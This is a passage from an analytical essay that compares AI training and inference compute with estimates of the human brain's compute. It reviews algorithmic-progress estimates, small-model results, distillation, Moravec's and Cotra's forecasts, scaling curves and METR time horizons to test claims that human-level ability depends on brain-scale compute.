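a year. The result depends heavily on k. One family had a k of 0.20, which gives a fourfold fall, and another had 0.12, which gives a twentyfold fall. Across the three families, the plausible range was 1 to 50.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. For each of a range of scores, the paper fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that score with the least training compute. The compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year, or by 60-fold when the lines that seemed more reliable were given more weight. "Catch-up" here means reaching a level that somebody has already reached, which is easier than reaching it for the first time. The paper forecasts a smaller fall for the following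 year, about 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure will be between 2 and 200.

In a post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho estimates that compute requirements fall about tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50, though he says half-jokingly that his answer could change from day to day. Ho also led the 2024 and 2025 studies, and MIRI used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, so these sources are not fully independent evidence that requirements fall severalfold a year. Still, nearly all the estimates show a faster fall than Cotra assumed in her report.

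*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), from a group at Tsinghua University, measures parameters instead of compute. It compares a model's size with the size that a reference model would need to do equally well. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), which builds on the idea, the group fitted the trend to 29 open models and found that capability per parameter doubled about every 3.3 months, or grew about twelvefold a year. A smaller model takes less compute to run, but not necessarily less to train, because developers can make up for its size by training it on more text.

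### Small models have gained much less

All of these estimates assume that new methods reduce the compute needed by the same factor for small models as for large ones. Ho and Denain's group say they didn't have enough data to check this. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested it in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small networks with old and new methods.

"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" starts from the claim that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The experiments removed modern improvements from a small transformer, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same level of performance. Together, the improvements tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Including published estimates for improvements that could not be tested, the total reduction was still less than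 a factor of 100.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from replacing the LSTM with the transformer. The LSTM is an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the two curves to the amounts of compute used in 2023 and estimated that the transformer would need 352 times less. With the other changes included, they could account for a total gain of 3,360 times, mostly from changes that matter more at larger scale.

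This is a long extrapolation. Their transformers had at most 29 million parameters, and they extended the curves to budgets about 100,000 times larger than those of their LSTM experiments. A modest error in the slope of either curve would change the 352 considerably.

Even so, the finding matters for GPT-3, because GPT-3 was already a transformer. Anyone who applies the 2012–2023 trend to it counts compute savings that OpenAI had already made. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the starting point matters using a series of increasingly large modern models. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two.

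A second set of experiments also found slow progress at small scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP per model. Efficiency improved 1.57-fold a year. Over the whole period, better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. They warn that large models may benefit more from the new designs and less from the better text. Their experiments covered only the initial training on text, and much recent progress comes from the reinforcement learning that follows it.

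### Six years after GPT-3

Suppose we apply the threefold rate to GPT-3 anyway. Its training took 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 31% of lifetime compute on the central estimate. Six years of threefold reductions would divide that by 3^6, or 729, leaving 4.3 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.04% of lifetime compute.

The other rates give very different answers:

| Fall per year | Compute for GPT-3's ability after six years (FLOP) | Share of lifetime compute |
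|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | 2 × 10^22 | 2% |
| 3-fold | 4 × 10^20 | 0.04% |
| 6-fold | 7 × 10^18 | 0.0007% |
| 16-fold | 2 × 10^16 | 0.000002% |
| 60-fold | 7 × 10^12 | less than a billionth of 1% |

The last row is impossible because nobody could train a model comparable to GPT-3 with 7 × 10^12 FLOP, which is what GPT-3 uses to write about 20 tokens. The compute in the row above could train a ten-million-parameter network on 300 million tokens, and the networks in Gundlach's experiments are about that size. MIRI's rates may be right for the first year or two after an ability appears, when large reductions in compute are still possible, but they can't continue for six years.

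The sixfold row also looks wrong when compared with a real program. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes discusses nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it takes three hours on eight H100 chips, which could do at most 9 × 10^19 FLOP in that time. That maximum is about 13 times the compute in the sixfold row, yet nanochat only reaches the ability of GPT-2, which is much weaker than GPT-3.

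GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train, and seven years later nanochat costs $73, a drop by a factor of 600. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6 and better use of the chips for 2.5. The remaining factor of 40 comes from better text and better learning methods, which reduce the FLOP required. If the same factor of 40 applied to GPT-3, training a model with its ability would now take 8 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.8% of lifetime compute.

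We can also multiply the reductions in compute that Gundlach and colleagues report for changes made after GPT-3. A better balance between parameters and text cuts compute by a factor of 3.7, dividing the network into blocks and using only a few of them cuts it by 2, and better text cuts it by up to 3. Together, these changes reduce GPT-3's compute by a factor of up to 22, to as little as 1.4% of lifetime compute. These rough calculations share some assumptions, but they agree with the slow rate that Patel and Han measured. On this evidence, 1% or 2% is more defensible than 0.04%.

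The true figure could still be lower. Epoch AI points to gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 OpenAI model that took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Epoch AI estimated how much compute the older GPT models would have needed to reach the higher score, and concluded that the compute required fell two- to fivefold a year. Over five years, that is a factor of about 30 to 3,000. A 30-fold fall again implies about 1% of lifetime compute, and a 3,000-fold fall about 0.01%.

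### What small models can do

Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, released in 2025, has 600 million parameters, about 1/300 as many as GPT-3. Before any training as a chatbot, it scores 52.8% on MMLU, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3 and 25% for random guessing. At one token a second, Qwen3-0.6B uses 1.2 × 10^9 FLOP/s, or 0.00012% of the central estimate of the brain's compute.

Training is another matter. Alibaba collected 36 trillion tokens for the Qwen3 family. If the smallest model read all of them, its training took

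6 × 6 × 10^8 × 3.6 × 10^13 = 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP

before we count attention. That is 41% of GPT-3's total, or 13% of a brain's lifetime compute. The cost of using a model with this score therefore fell about 300-fold in five years, while the cost of training this particular one barely fell by half.

The explanation is that a company trains a model once but may run it billions of times, so it is worth spending more on training to get a smaller model. Patel and Han say that leading models now learn from up to 100 times more text than would be best if training were the only cost. Qwen3-0.6B shows how little compute it can take to run a model with this ability, but not how little it could take to train one.

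Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a slightly larger related model also from 2025, has four billion parameters and writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. It scores 65.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. GPT-4 scored under 40% on questions of this kind, and people with advanced training in the relevant subject score about 65% to 70%.

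We can compare the model with a specialist by the task:

- **Model:** 20,000 tokens × 8 × 10^9 FLOP = 1.6 × 10^14 FLOP
- **Specialist:** 15 minutes × 10^15 FLOP/s = 9 × 10^17 FLOP

The model uses about 0.02% as much compute as the brain, which is below the lowest threshold for a "sizeable share". The number of tokens and the fifteen minutes are assumptions, and counting attention would add to the model's total. If only a tenth of the brain works on the question, the share rises to 0.2%. If the brain also runs at 10^13 FLOP/s, it rises to 18%. So the result counts against the method-bound claim for this kind of exam, but someone with a low estimate of the brain's compute can still reject that conclusion.

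### The teacher's bill

Developers often train small models by distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's ability and took 3% as much compute to train. But DistilBERT couldn't have existed without the teacher, so producing it took 103% of the teacher's training compute in total.

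The teacher model can also generate training text for the student. Microsoft's Phi-2, from 2023, has 2.7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about a fourteenth of GPT-3's. It scored 56.7% on MMLU. However, GPT-3.5 generated some of its training text, and GPT-4 helped select the rest. By outside estimates, GPT-4 alone took about 60 times as much compute to train as GPT-3. Earlier Qwen models generated trillions of the tokens in Qwen3's training data. If a model with 72 billion parameters generated one trillion of them, that took 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than training Qwen3-0.6B.

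How much this matters depends on which claim we are testing. For the method-bound claim, a small network that can answer the questions proves that a network of that size is enough, however it learned. Anyone who wants to add the teacher's compute should consider that people also learn from teachers, and that a physicist didn't have to rediscover physics.

For the arrival claim, the teacher's compute has to count, because the teacher had the ability first. Distillation helps explain why the first systems need so much compute, since the versions that need less have to copy one that used more. Epoch AI similarly argues that distillation lets a developer reach an existing level of ability with less compute, but doesn't let the developer of the largest model go further with the same compute.

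Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason the compute needed to run a model of fixed quality has been falling about threefold a year. If he is right, the decline depends partly on the largest models continuing to improve, and it might slow if they stopped, even if small networks were far from their limits.

### Facts take up space

A small model can also score well on a test despite having lost factual knowledge. A network has to store facts such as the year a museum opened, because it can't work them out as it could the answer to an arithmetic problem. Li (2026) argues in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that networks can learn to reason with fewer and fewer parameters, while each arbitrary fact still takes up a fixed amount of space. Earlier experiments suggest that a network stores about 2 to 4 bits of facts per parameter.

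Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, from well-known facts to the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. Models' scores rose steadily with their number of parameters. Li then checked 100 open models with known release dates to see whether newer models scored higher than older ones of the same size. If facts had become easier to store at the rate of the densing law, scores should have risen by 0.0129 a month, where 1 is a perfect score. They rose by 0.0013, which Li could not distinguish from zero.

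Li takes this to mean that factual knowledge doesn't compress. The data rule out the fast trend, but not a slower one. The upper end of the 95% interval is 0.0033 a month, about a quarter of the predicted rate. At that rate, the number of parameters needed to store a given set of facts would halve about every 14 months.

At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, GPT-3 can store 44 to 88 gigabytes of facts, and Qwen3-0.6B can store 0.15 to 0.3 gigabytes. So although Qwen3-0.6B scores higher on MMLU, its knowledge can't be as broad as GPT-3's unless GPT-3 left nearly all of its capacity unused. GPT-4 and Qwen3-4B differ in a similar way. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B did much better than GPT-4 on GPQA, but its base version scored 73% to GPT-4's 86% on MMLU, which relies more on memory.

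This limit applies to memory, however, and we can infer little about FLOP from it. Li found that in models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the total number of parameters predicts knowledge better than the number in use. A network can therefore store many facts in parameters that are idle most of the time, and it can also look facts up. At 2 bits per parameter, the ten gigabytes that Byrnes guesses for a person's cortex would take 40 billion parameters, or 0.04% of 10^14 synapses. If his disputed guess is even roughly right, storing facts doesn't require a model anywhere near the size of a brain.

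### Which claims survive

The results are consistent with the arrival claim, but this test could not have ruled it out. Deep Blue and the 486 fit the claim's pattern of a first system that needs a lot of compute and successors that need less, as do GPT-4 and the small Qwen model. This doesn't show that the first systems had to appear near brain scale.

The method-bound claim looks doubtful for exams, where small networks probably do as well as specialists with less than 0.1% of the compute. It could still be right about work that takes days, or about the whole range of things a person can do, which no model with four billion parameters comes close to matching. The necessity claim looks doubtful for exams for the same reason, and it is false for chess on any serious estimate of the brain's compute.

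### What a floor would look like

There must be some minimum amount of compute, because a program that does no arithmetic can't answer questions. The decline so far in the compute needed shows only that we haven't reached that minimum. Stockfish's ratings may show what getting close to it would look like. Halving its search from 17.5 million positions a move lowered its rating by 14 points, but the last halving, to 4,300, lowered it by 335. The experimenter suspected that better programs would do little to help on very slow machines.

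Gundlach's finding that progress has been slow at small scale could be an early sign of the same thing in language models. It could also mean only that the transformer's advantage grows with size, or that developers have put most of their effort into large models. Hardly anyone tunes Stockfish to search only a few thousand positions, which may also explain part of its steep decline.

To find a floor for a fixed ability, we would record the least compute that any system needed for it each year, including the compute of any teacher model if we were studying training. We would test the ability with fresh questions, so that developers couldn't train their models on the answers. If there is a floor, this minimum should stop falling for several years, even while people compete to lower it. Networks of different designs should reach about the same minimum, and new methods should keep improving larger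 models without helping those near the floor.

The height of the floor matters as much as its existence. On the central brain estimate, a floor would support the method-bound claim for GPQA only if it were at least 9 × 10^14 FLOP per question, which is 0.1% of what the specialist's brain uses. Qwen3-4B already appears to need only about a fifth of that minimum.

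## Checking forecasts based on brain compute against what happened

In the early 1970s, Hans Moravec was trying to make a computer perceive depth using a pair of cameras, but his laboratory's machine was far too slow. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed that existing computers were already fast enough for human-like intelligence and that researchers only lacked some theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec thought they mainly lacked speed, and he began to estimate when computers would be fast enough. His forecasts, published decades in advance, are an early version of the arrival claim.

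### Moravec and the retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions a second. He assumed that the retina checks about a million points ten times a second and that a robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each check. He then scaled up by volume. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain. In his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, he had scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got 10^13.

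In the book he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to match it by 2030. Ten years later he thought ten times that speed was needed, but he still expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s, because the price of computing had begun to fall faster. If performance doubles every year, as he thought it was doing in the late 1990s, a tenfold increase takes a little over three years.

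The hardware dates held up well. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech that cost about $6 million and ran at over 10^13 operations a second, years before Moravec's deadline. By 2017 a $700 graphics card could match that speed. Programs that could hold a conversation and write essays also appeared around 2020, as he might have hoped.

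But they didn't appear on cheap machines. Moravec thought nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to make one artificial person "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available", so he based his predicted date on $1,000 computers. A machine running at 10^14 FLOP/s would have needed about a hundred years to train GPT-3. Moravec foresaw part of the solution, expecting factories to train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times more powerful than the ones inside them, then copy the results. A machine 1,000 times faster, running at 10^17 FLOP/s, would train GPT-3 in five weeks.

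Moravec was less successful at predicting the order in which abilities would arrive. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that by 2010 robots with the minds of lizards, running at 5 × 10^9 instructions a second, would dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. Mouse-like robots would need 10^11 and monkey-like ones 5 × 10^12. Abstract reasoning would come last, at 10^14, in robots that equalled people by 2040. Desktop computers passed the lizard's speed in the early 2000s, but in 2010 shops sold robot vacuum cleaners and no robot that could also dust. GPT-3 could later write an essay with about three or four times the computing power he gave for a mouse-like robot.

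Moravec said he would be proved wrong if robots still lacked specific skills once they had enough computing power to match the whole brain. Robots' failure to do chores with a lizard's level of computing power is a smaller example of this. They lacked training data and good methods for years after they had the speed, as we would expect if the match between AI and brain compute were an accident.

One of Moravec's checks also no longer holds. He calculated that Deep Blue was as fast as a general computer running 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Kasparov might plausibly use a thirtieth of his brain's power for chess, so Moravec took this as support for his figure. However, Stockfish reaches Kasparov's level at about 7 × 10^7 instructions a second. The same reasoning would now put the whole brain at 2 × 10^9, only twice his figure for the retina. The agreement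 in 1997 resulted from how people wrote chess programs at the time and was not evidence about the brain.

### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra's 2020 report has a narrower target. She asked when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's summary lists six ways in which she used biology to guess the training compute with 2020 methods:

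| Anchor | What it assumes training must match | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-like network, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A brain-like network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
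| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after weeks or years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the nervous activity since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The last 10% of the weight covers the possibility that all six are too low.

The three neural network anchors have most of the weight in Cotra's forecast. Karnofsky explains in *Forecasting transformative AI* that Cotra assumed a network about ten times the size of the brain, in case engineers are less efficient than evolution. She used trends in existing networks to estimate how many examples it would need. The horizon is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. The effect of a change is clear at once when a network predicts the next word, but it might take months to see when a network learns to run a company, so each example requires far more compute.

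For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 of our ancestors and their relatives were alive at any time and that on average each had the nervous system of a tiny worm.

The lifetime anchor most resembles GPT-3's match with the brain, and Cotra trusted it least. Her median for this anchor is 10,000 times the central estimate of lifetime compute. She thought a lower figure implausible for two reasons. Human inventions usually do worse than nature on measures like efficiency, and a low figure would have implied a substantial chance that AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft program, had already used enough compute to transform the world. The second reason is a sensible use of evidence, and it means there was already evidence against the simplest version of the arrival claim before Cotra made her forecast.

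To turn FLOP estimates into dates, she assumed that better methods would halve the compute required every two to three years and that hardware prices would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending would double every two years from 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. The resulting median date for a transformative model was 2052, which she rounded to 2050, and the chance of one before 2030 was about 8%.

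### Did the anchors do any work?

In February 2026, Scott Alexander revisited this forecast on Astral Codex Ten. He argues that Cotra was right about most of what her critics attacked but badly wrong about one input. He measures progress in effective compute, which is the FLOP available multiplied by how efficiently people use them. Cotra's assumptions and those in a later model by Tom Davidson imply that effective compute would grow about 3.6 times a year. The actual figure, based on Epoch AI's data, was about 10.7.

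About three-quarters of the gap, on a logarithmic scale, comes from Cotra underestimating algorithmic progress. The 10.7 is the product of compute growing 3.6 times a year and methods becoming 3 times more efficient each year. Cotra assumed that methods would improve by only 1.3 times a year, which leaves about 2.8 for compute. She was therefore fairly close on the rapid growth in spending and hardware.

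Her estimate of how fast methods would improve came mainly from a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed score had halved every 16 months, or fallen 1.7-fold a year. She assumed a slower rate because she expected progress to be harder on a broad goal than on a narrow test. She also wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". If she had used the study's rate, effective compute in her model would have grown about 4.7-fold a year, still less than half the actual rate.

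With Epoch AI's numbers, the forecast moves to about 2030. John Crox got that date by rerunning Davidson's model, which also includes AI speeding up AI research, so it isn't strictly a corrected version of Cotra's forecast. Alexander judges the new date by its agreement with what informed people now expect. The date can't yet be checked against what happened, because nobody has built a transformative model in Cotra's sense.

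Suppose the date does turn out to be right. Would that vindicate the anchors? A simple calculation suggests that it would mostly vindicate the growth model. Start with GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and let effective compute grow at a constant rate until it reaches each anchor's median:

| Anchor | Growth needed, in orders of magnitude | Date at 3.6 times a year | Date at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
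| Lifetime | 4.5 | 2028 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 8.5 | 2035 | 2028 |
| Genome | 9.5 | 2037 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 11 | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 13.5 | 2044 | 2033 |
| Evolution | 17.5 | 2051 | 2037 |

(Cotra's own dates are later because she expected growth to slow.)

At the faster rate, anchors that differ by thirteen orders of magnitude give dates only thirteen years apart. Someone who knew nothing about the brain and guessed any requirement from 10^32 to 10^37 FLOP would have named a year between 2028 and 2033. Alexander likewise reports that the forecast hardly changes with only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. He can't tell whether Cotra's average was well chosen or lucky.

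If a transformative model required 10^60 FLOP, it would not arrive until the mid-2050s even at the faster rate. Its arrival around 2030 would therefore be evidence against requirements that large, but would hardly help us choose between a requirement based on the brain and one a thousand times higher or lower.

The lifetime anchor is the only one we can already check. By outside estimates, xAI trained Grok 4 with 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. If training methods had become three times as efficient each year since 2020, that was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods, ten times the anchor's median. Grok 4 did not cause economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. This barely counts against Cotra's overall forecast, since she gave the anchor a weight of only 5%, but it is evidence against the view that a brain's lifetime compute, even multiplied by 10,000, is enough for the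 full range of human work.

Alexander also argues that Cotra's short-horizon anchor is wrong, because AI can already do tasks that take people hours and still isn't AGI. This seems to confuse the length of the tasks a finished model can do with Cotra's horizon, which is how long training must wait for feedback. Karnofsky pointed out in 2021 that a model trained only to write a good next sentence could write a whole essay by repeating that step. If long work often breaks down into short steps like this, training might need less compute than the medium and long horizons imply, and the short-horizon anchor remains viable until at least 2028.

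### Test scores and brain-sized networks

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden tried to forecast from test scores alone and then compare the result with the brain. He took the scores of the eight versions of GPT-3 on 11 kinds of language task, from translation to arithmetic, and rescaled them so that 0 meant random guessing and 1 meant the best result he thought possible. He then fitted straight lines and S-shaped curves to the scores and extended them to larger models.

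The curves suggested that nearly perfect scores would require at least three more orders of magnitude of training compute. Finnveden thought it more likely than not that developers would reach them after five or six. The network size this implied was close to Cotra's median parameter count for a transformative model, which came from her brain estimate. He took the agreement as some evidence that her median was about right, but the evidence was weak because her 80% range ran from 3 × 10^11 parameters, not much larger than GPT-3, to 10^18.

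His trend held for the next few models. *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*, a 2022 follow-up, added Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, whose average score fell right on the curve. He was slightly disappointed, because he had expected two years of better methods to lift the score above the curve. He later added GPT-4, for which only four of the tests had published results, and its average was on the curve too.

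The agreement with the brain did not last as long. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that developers had been training networks that were too large on too little text. With a better balance, they could reach a given score with less compute, so Finnveden's test-score forecast should have moved to an earlier date. But the finding also meant that a brain-sized network needs much more text than Cotra had assumed. When Finnveden put the new figures into a copy of her model, the median for the neural network anchors rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude.

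One reader estimated from a graph that the compute needed to reach a given test score had fallen by about two orders of magnitude. Finnveden doubted the method, and the two studies measure prediction errors in units that are hard to compare. If the reader was roughly right, two forecasts that had seemed to confirm each other in 2020 would now be more than four orders of magnitude apart, even though nothing about brains or the tests had changed. Part of the original agreement came from a mistaken rule for how much text to train a network on.

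Later models show that near-human scores don't require a network anywhere near the brain's size. GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a short passage, where people score about 95.6%. It used about 60 times GPT-3's training compute, an increase of less than two orders of magnitude. Qwen3.5, which scores well above GPT-4 on Epoch AI's capability index, has 397 billion parameters, or 0.2% of Finnveden's figure of 2 × 10^14 synapses for the brain.

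Finnveden was right to be cautious about what such scores mean. He guessed that a model could get nearly perfect scores on all these tests and still be much worse than people at many important tasks.

### After training passed a lifetime

By 2022, PaLM had been trained with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the central estimate of a brain's lifetime compute. GPT-4 came out the next year, and its training took roughly 20 times that estimate. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. In January 2026, METR published an estimate of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4's horizon.

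A lifetime of brain compute is enough for a person to learn to carry out projects that last months. If the central estimate of brain compute is right, GPT-4's training used more compute than that without reaching human-level ability, so it was far less efficient than human learning. If the brain instead runs at 10^17 FLOP/s, GPT-4's training used only a fifth of a lifetime's compute, and its weakness at long projects is less surprising.

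Ability then rose fast. In 2026, METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, nearly 300 times GPT-4's. METR treats figures above 16 hours as unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Anthropic hasn't published the model's training compute, so we can't tell how many lifetimes of brain compute its training took.

The arrival claim holds only if human-level ability follows within a few years of models passing brain scale. If "a few" means five, the deadline on the central estimate is 2027, counting from PaLM. For a brain at 10^17 FLOP/s, a lifetime is 10^26 FLOP, which leading models passed by 2025, so the deadline is 2030. For a brain at 10^13 FLOP/s, GPT-3 had already used 31 lifetimes of compute, and the deadline has passed. A 50% success rate on two-day programming tasks is well short of everything a person can do, so the claim has failed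 on the low estimate. It is still open on the other two, but by about 2030 the deadline will have passed for every serious estimate.

### Why the curves don't bend

If brain-scale compute mattered in itself, we might expect ability to jump when models reach it. The best-known measurements show nothing of the kind. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's error in predicting text falls as a power of the compute used to train it, approximately

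error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Multiplying compute by ten multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. That is an 11% reduction whether compute goes from 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP or from 10^24 to 10^25. A formula like this has no special point, at brain scale or anywhere else. Prediction error is also an average over a huge number of facts and skills that a network learns at different times, which would hide a jump in any one of them.

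Single skills can improve abruptly. In Finnveden's data, scores on arithmetic and unscrambling words hardly improved at first, then rose quickly in the larger versions of GPT-3. He attributed this to narrow tasks becoming easy once a model learns the trick. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* also reports, more generally, that compute predicts combined scores moderately well and scores on individual tasks less well.

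A fairer check on brain scale would vary the compute while keeping the training text and method the same. The versions of GPT-3 did this, but all of them used less compute than the central estimate for a brain's lifetime. Meta's Llama 3.1 models fall on both sides of that estimate, and Meta trained all three sizes on about 15 trillion tokens each, by nearly the same method. The last column gives their scores on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests and is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

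| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Brain lifetimes | Score (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 × 10^23 | 0.7 | 115 (104 to 121) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 × 10^24 | 6 | 125 (120 to 127) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4 × 10^25 | 40 | 129 (125 to 131) |

The score rises by ten points across the lifetime mark and by less than four after it. Gains also shrink across six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, which score from 87 at half a billion parameters to 119 at 32 billion, though all six are tiny compared with a brain. Intervals this wide could hide a jump of a few points at brain scale, but not a dramatic one. The experiment also can't separate the effect of training compute from that of compute per token written, because larger models use more of both. Separating them would require training networks of one size for different lengths of time.

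A supporter of the accident view will say that we should expect smooth curves if the brain's compute is an arbitrary point on the line. A supporter of the dependence view can fairly reply that their view doesn't require a jump. Human ability is at some point on the curve, and the question is how much compute a network needs to reach it. Smooth curves therefore refute only the idea of a threshold at brain scale. But the curves also move down and to the left as methods improve, so the compute needed to reach human ability depends on the year.

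### How much came from better methods?

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first of its reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before they answer. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026, 36 points above GPT-4.

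The Llama scores give a rough idea of how much of this scale alone could explain. A tenfold increase in training compute added about 11 points between the two smaller models and 4.5 between the two larger ones. Training compute for leading models has grown 3.6 to 5 times a year. At those rates, the added compute would raise scores by 2.5 to 7.5 points a year, or about a fifth to a half of the 14. The rest would have to come from better methods, better data and more compute spent on each answer. This estimate extrapolates a long way from only three models, none of which is near today's leaders.

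Some direct comparisons show the same pattern. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI described as its largest model when it came out in February 2025, scored 138. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released two months earlier, scored 143. DeepSeek's V3 scored 133, and R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further in reasoning, scored 140. DeepSeek reported that this further training took only about 5% as many chip-hours as training V3 had.

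OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 137, compared with GPT-4's 126, after using about as much training compute as GPT-3, or a third of the central estimate for a brain's lifetime compute. If the faster progress since 2024 came from leading models passing some brain-like threshold, a model trained with less compute than that estimate shouldn't show the same gains. But gpt-oss-20b may have learned partly from larger models, in which case a test of the arrival claim has to include their compute too.

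Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight possible growth curves by how well each predicts later results. On three of four measures, the best fit is a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models start higher and improve two to three times as fast. Epoch AI is cautious about the cause, because developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer in the same few months, and the data can't separate the effects. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated that growth in its index of AI capabilities sped up from about 8 to 15 points a year in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models.

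The acceleration may also be limited to certain kinds of tasks. The three measures that show it rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth, WeirdML, gives models five attempts to submit working code, without tools, and shows no acceleration. However, it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so an acceleration might not show up in its data.

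Compute still matters. A model that reasons for 20,000 tokens before answering uses 40 times as much compute as one that answers in 500, even if both took the same compute to train. The method-bound claim is about compute per task, so this extra compute counts as scale. Someone who holds the dependence view could argue that reasoning models improved because the compute they use on a hard problem is now closer to what a brain uses.

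METR's long tasks would allow a test of this. At the central estimate, a brain uses about 6 × 10^19 FLOP in 16 hours, or two working days. A model with 50 billion active parameters would use 1% of that to process about 6 million tokens and 0.1% to process about 600,000, counting both the text it reads and the text it writes. If such a model can finish a two-day job in fewer than 600,000 tokens, the method-bound claim is in doubt for long programming work as well as for exams. If it needs tens of millions, it is using a sizeable share of the brain's compute. Companies could answer the question for their leading models by publishing the number of active parameters and the tokens used on each task.
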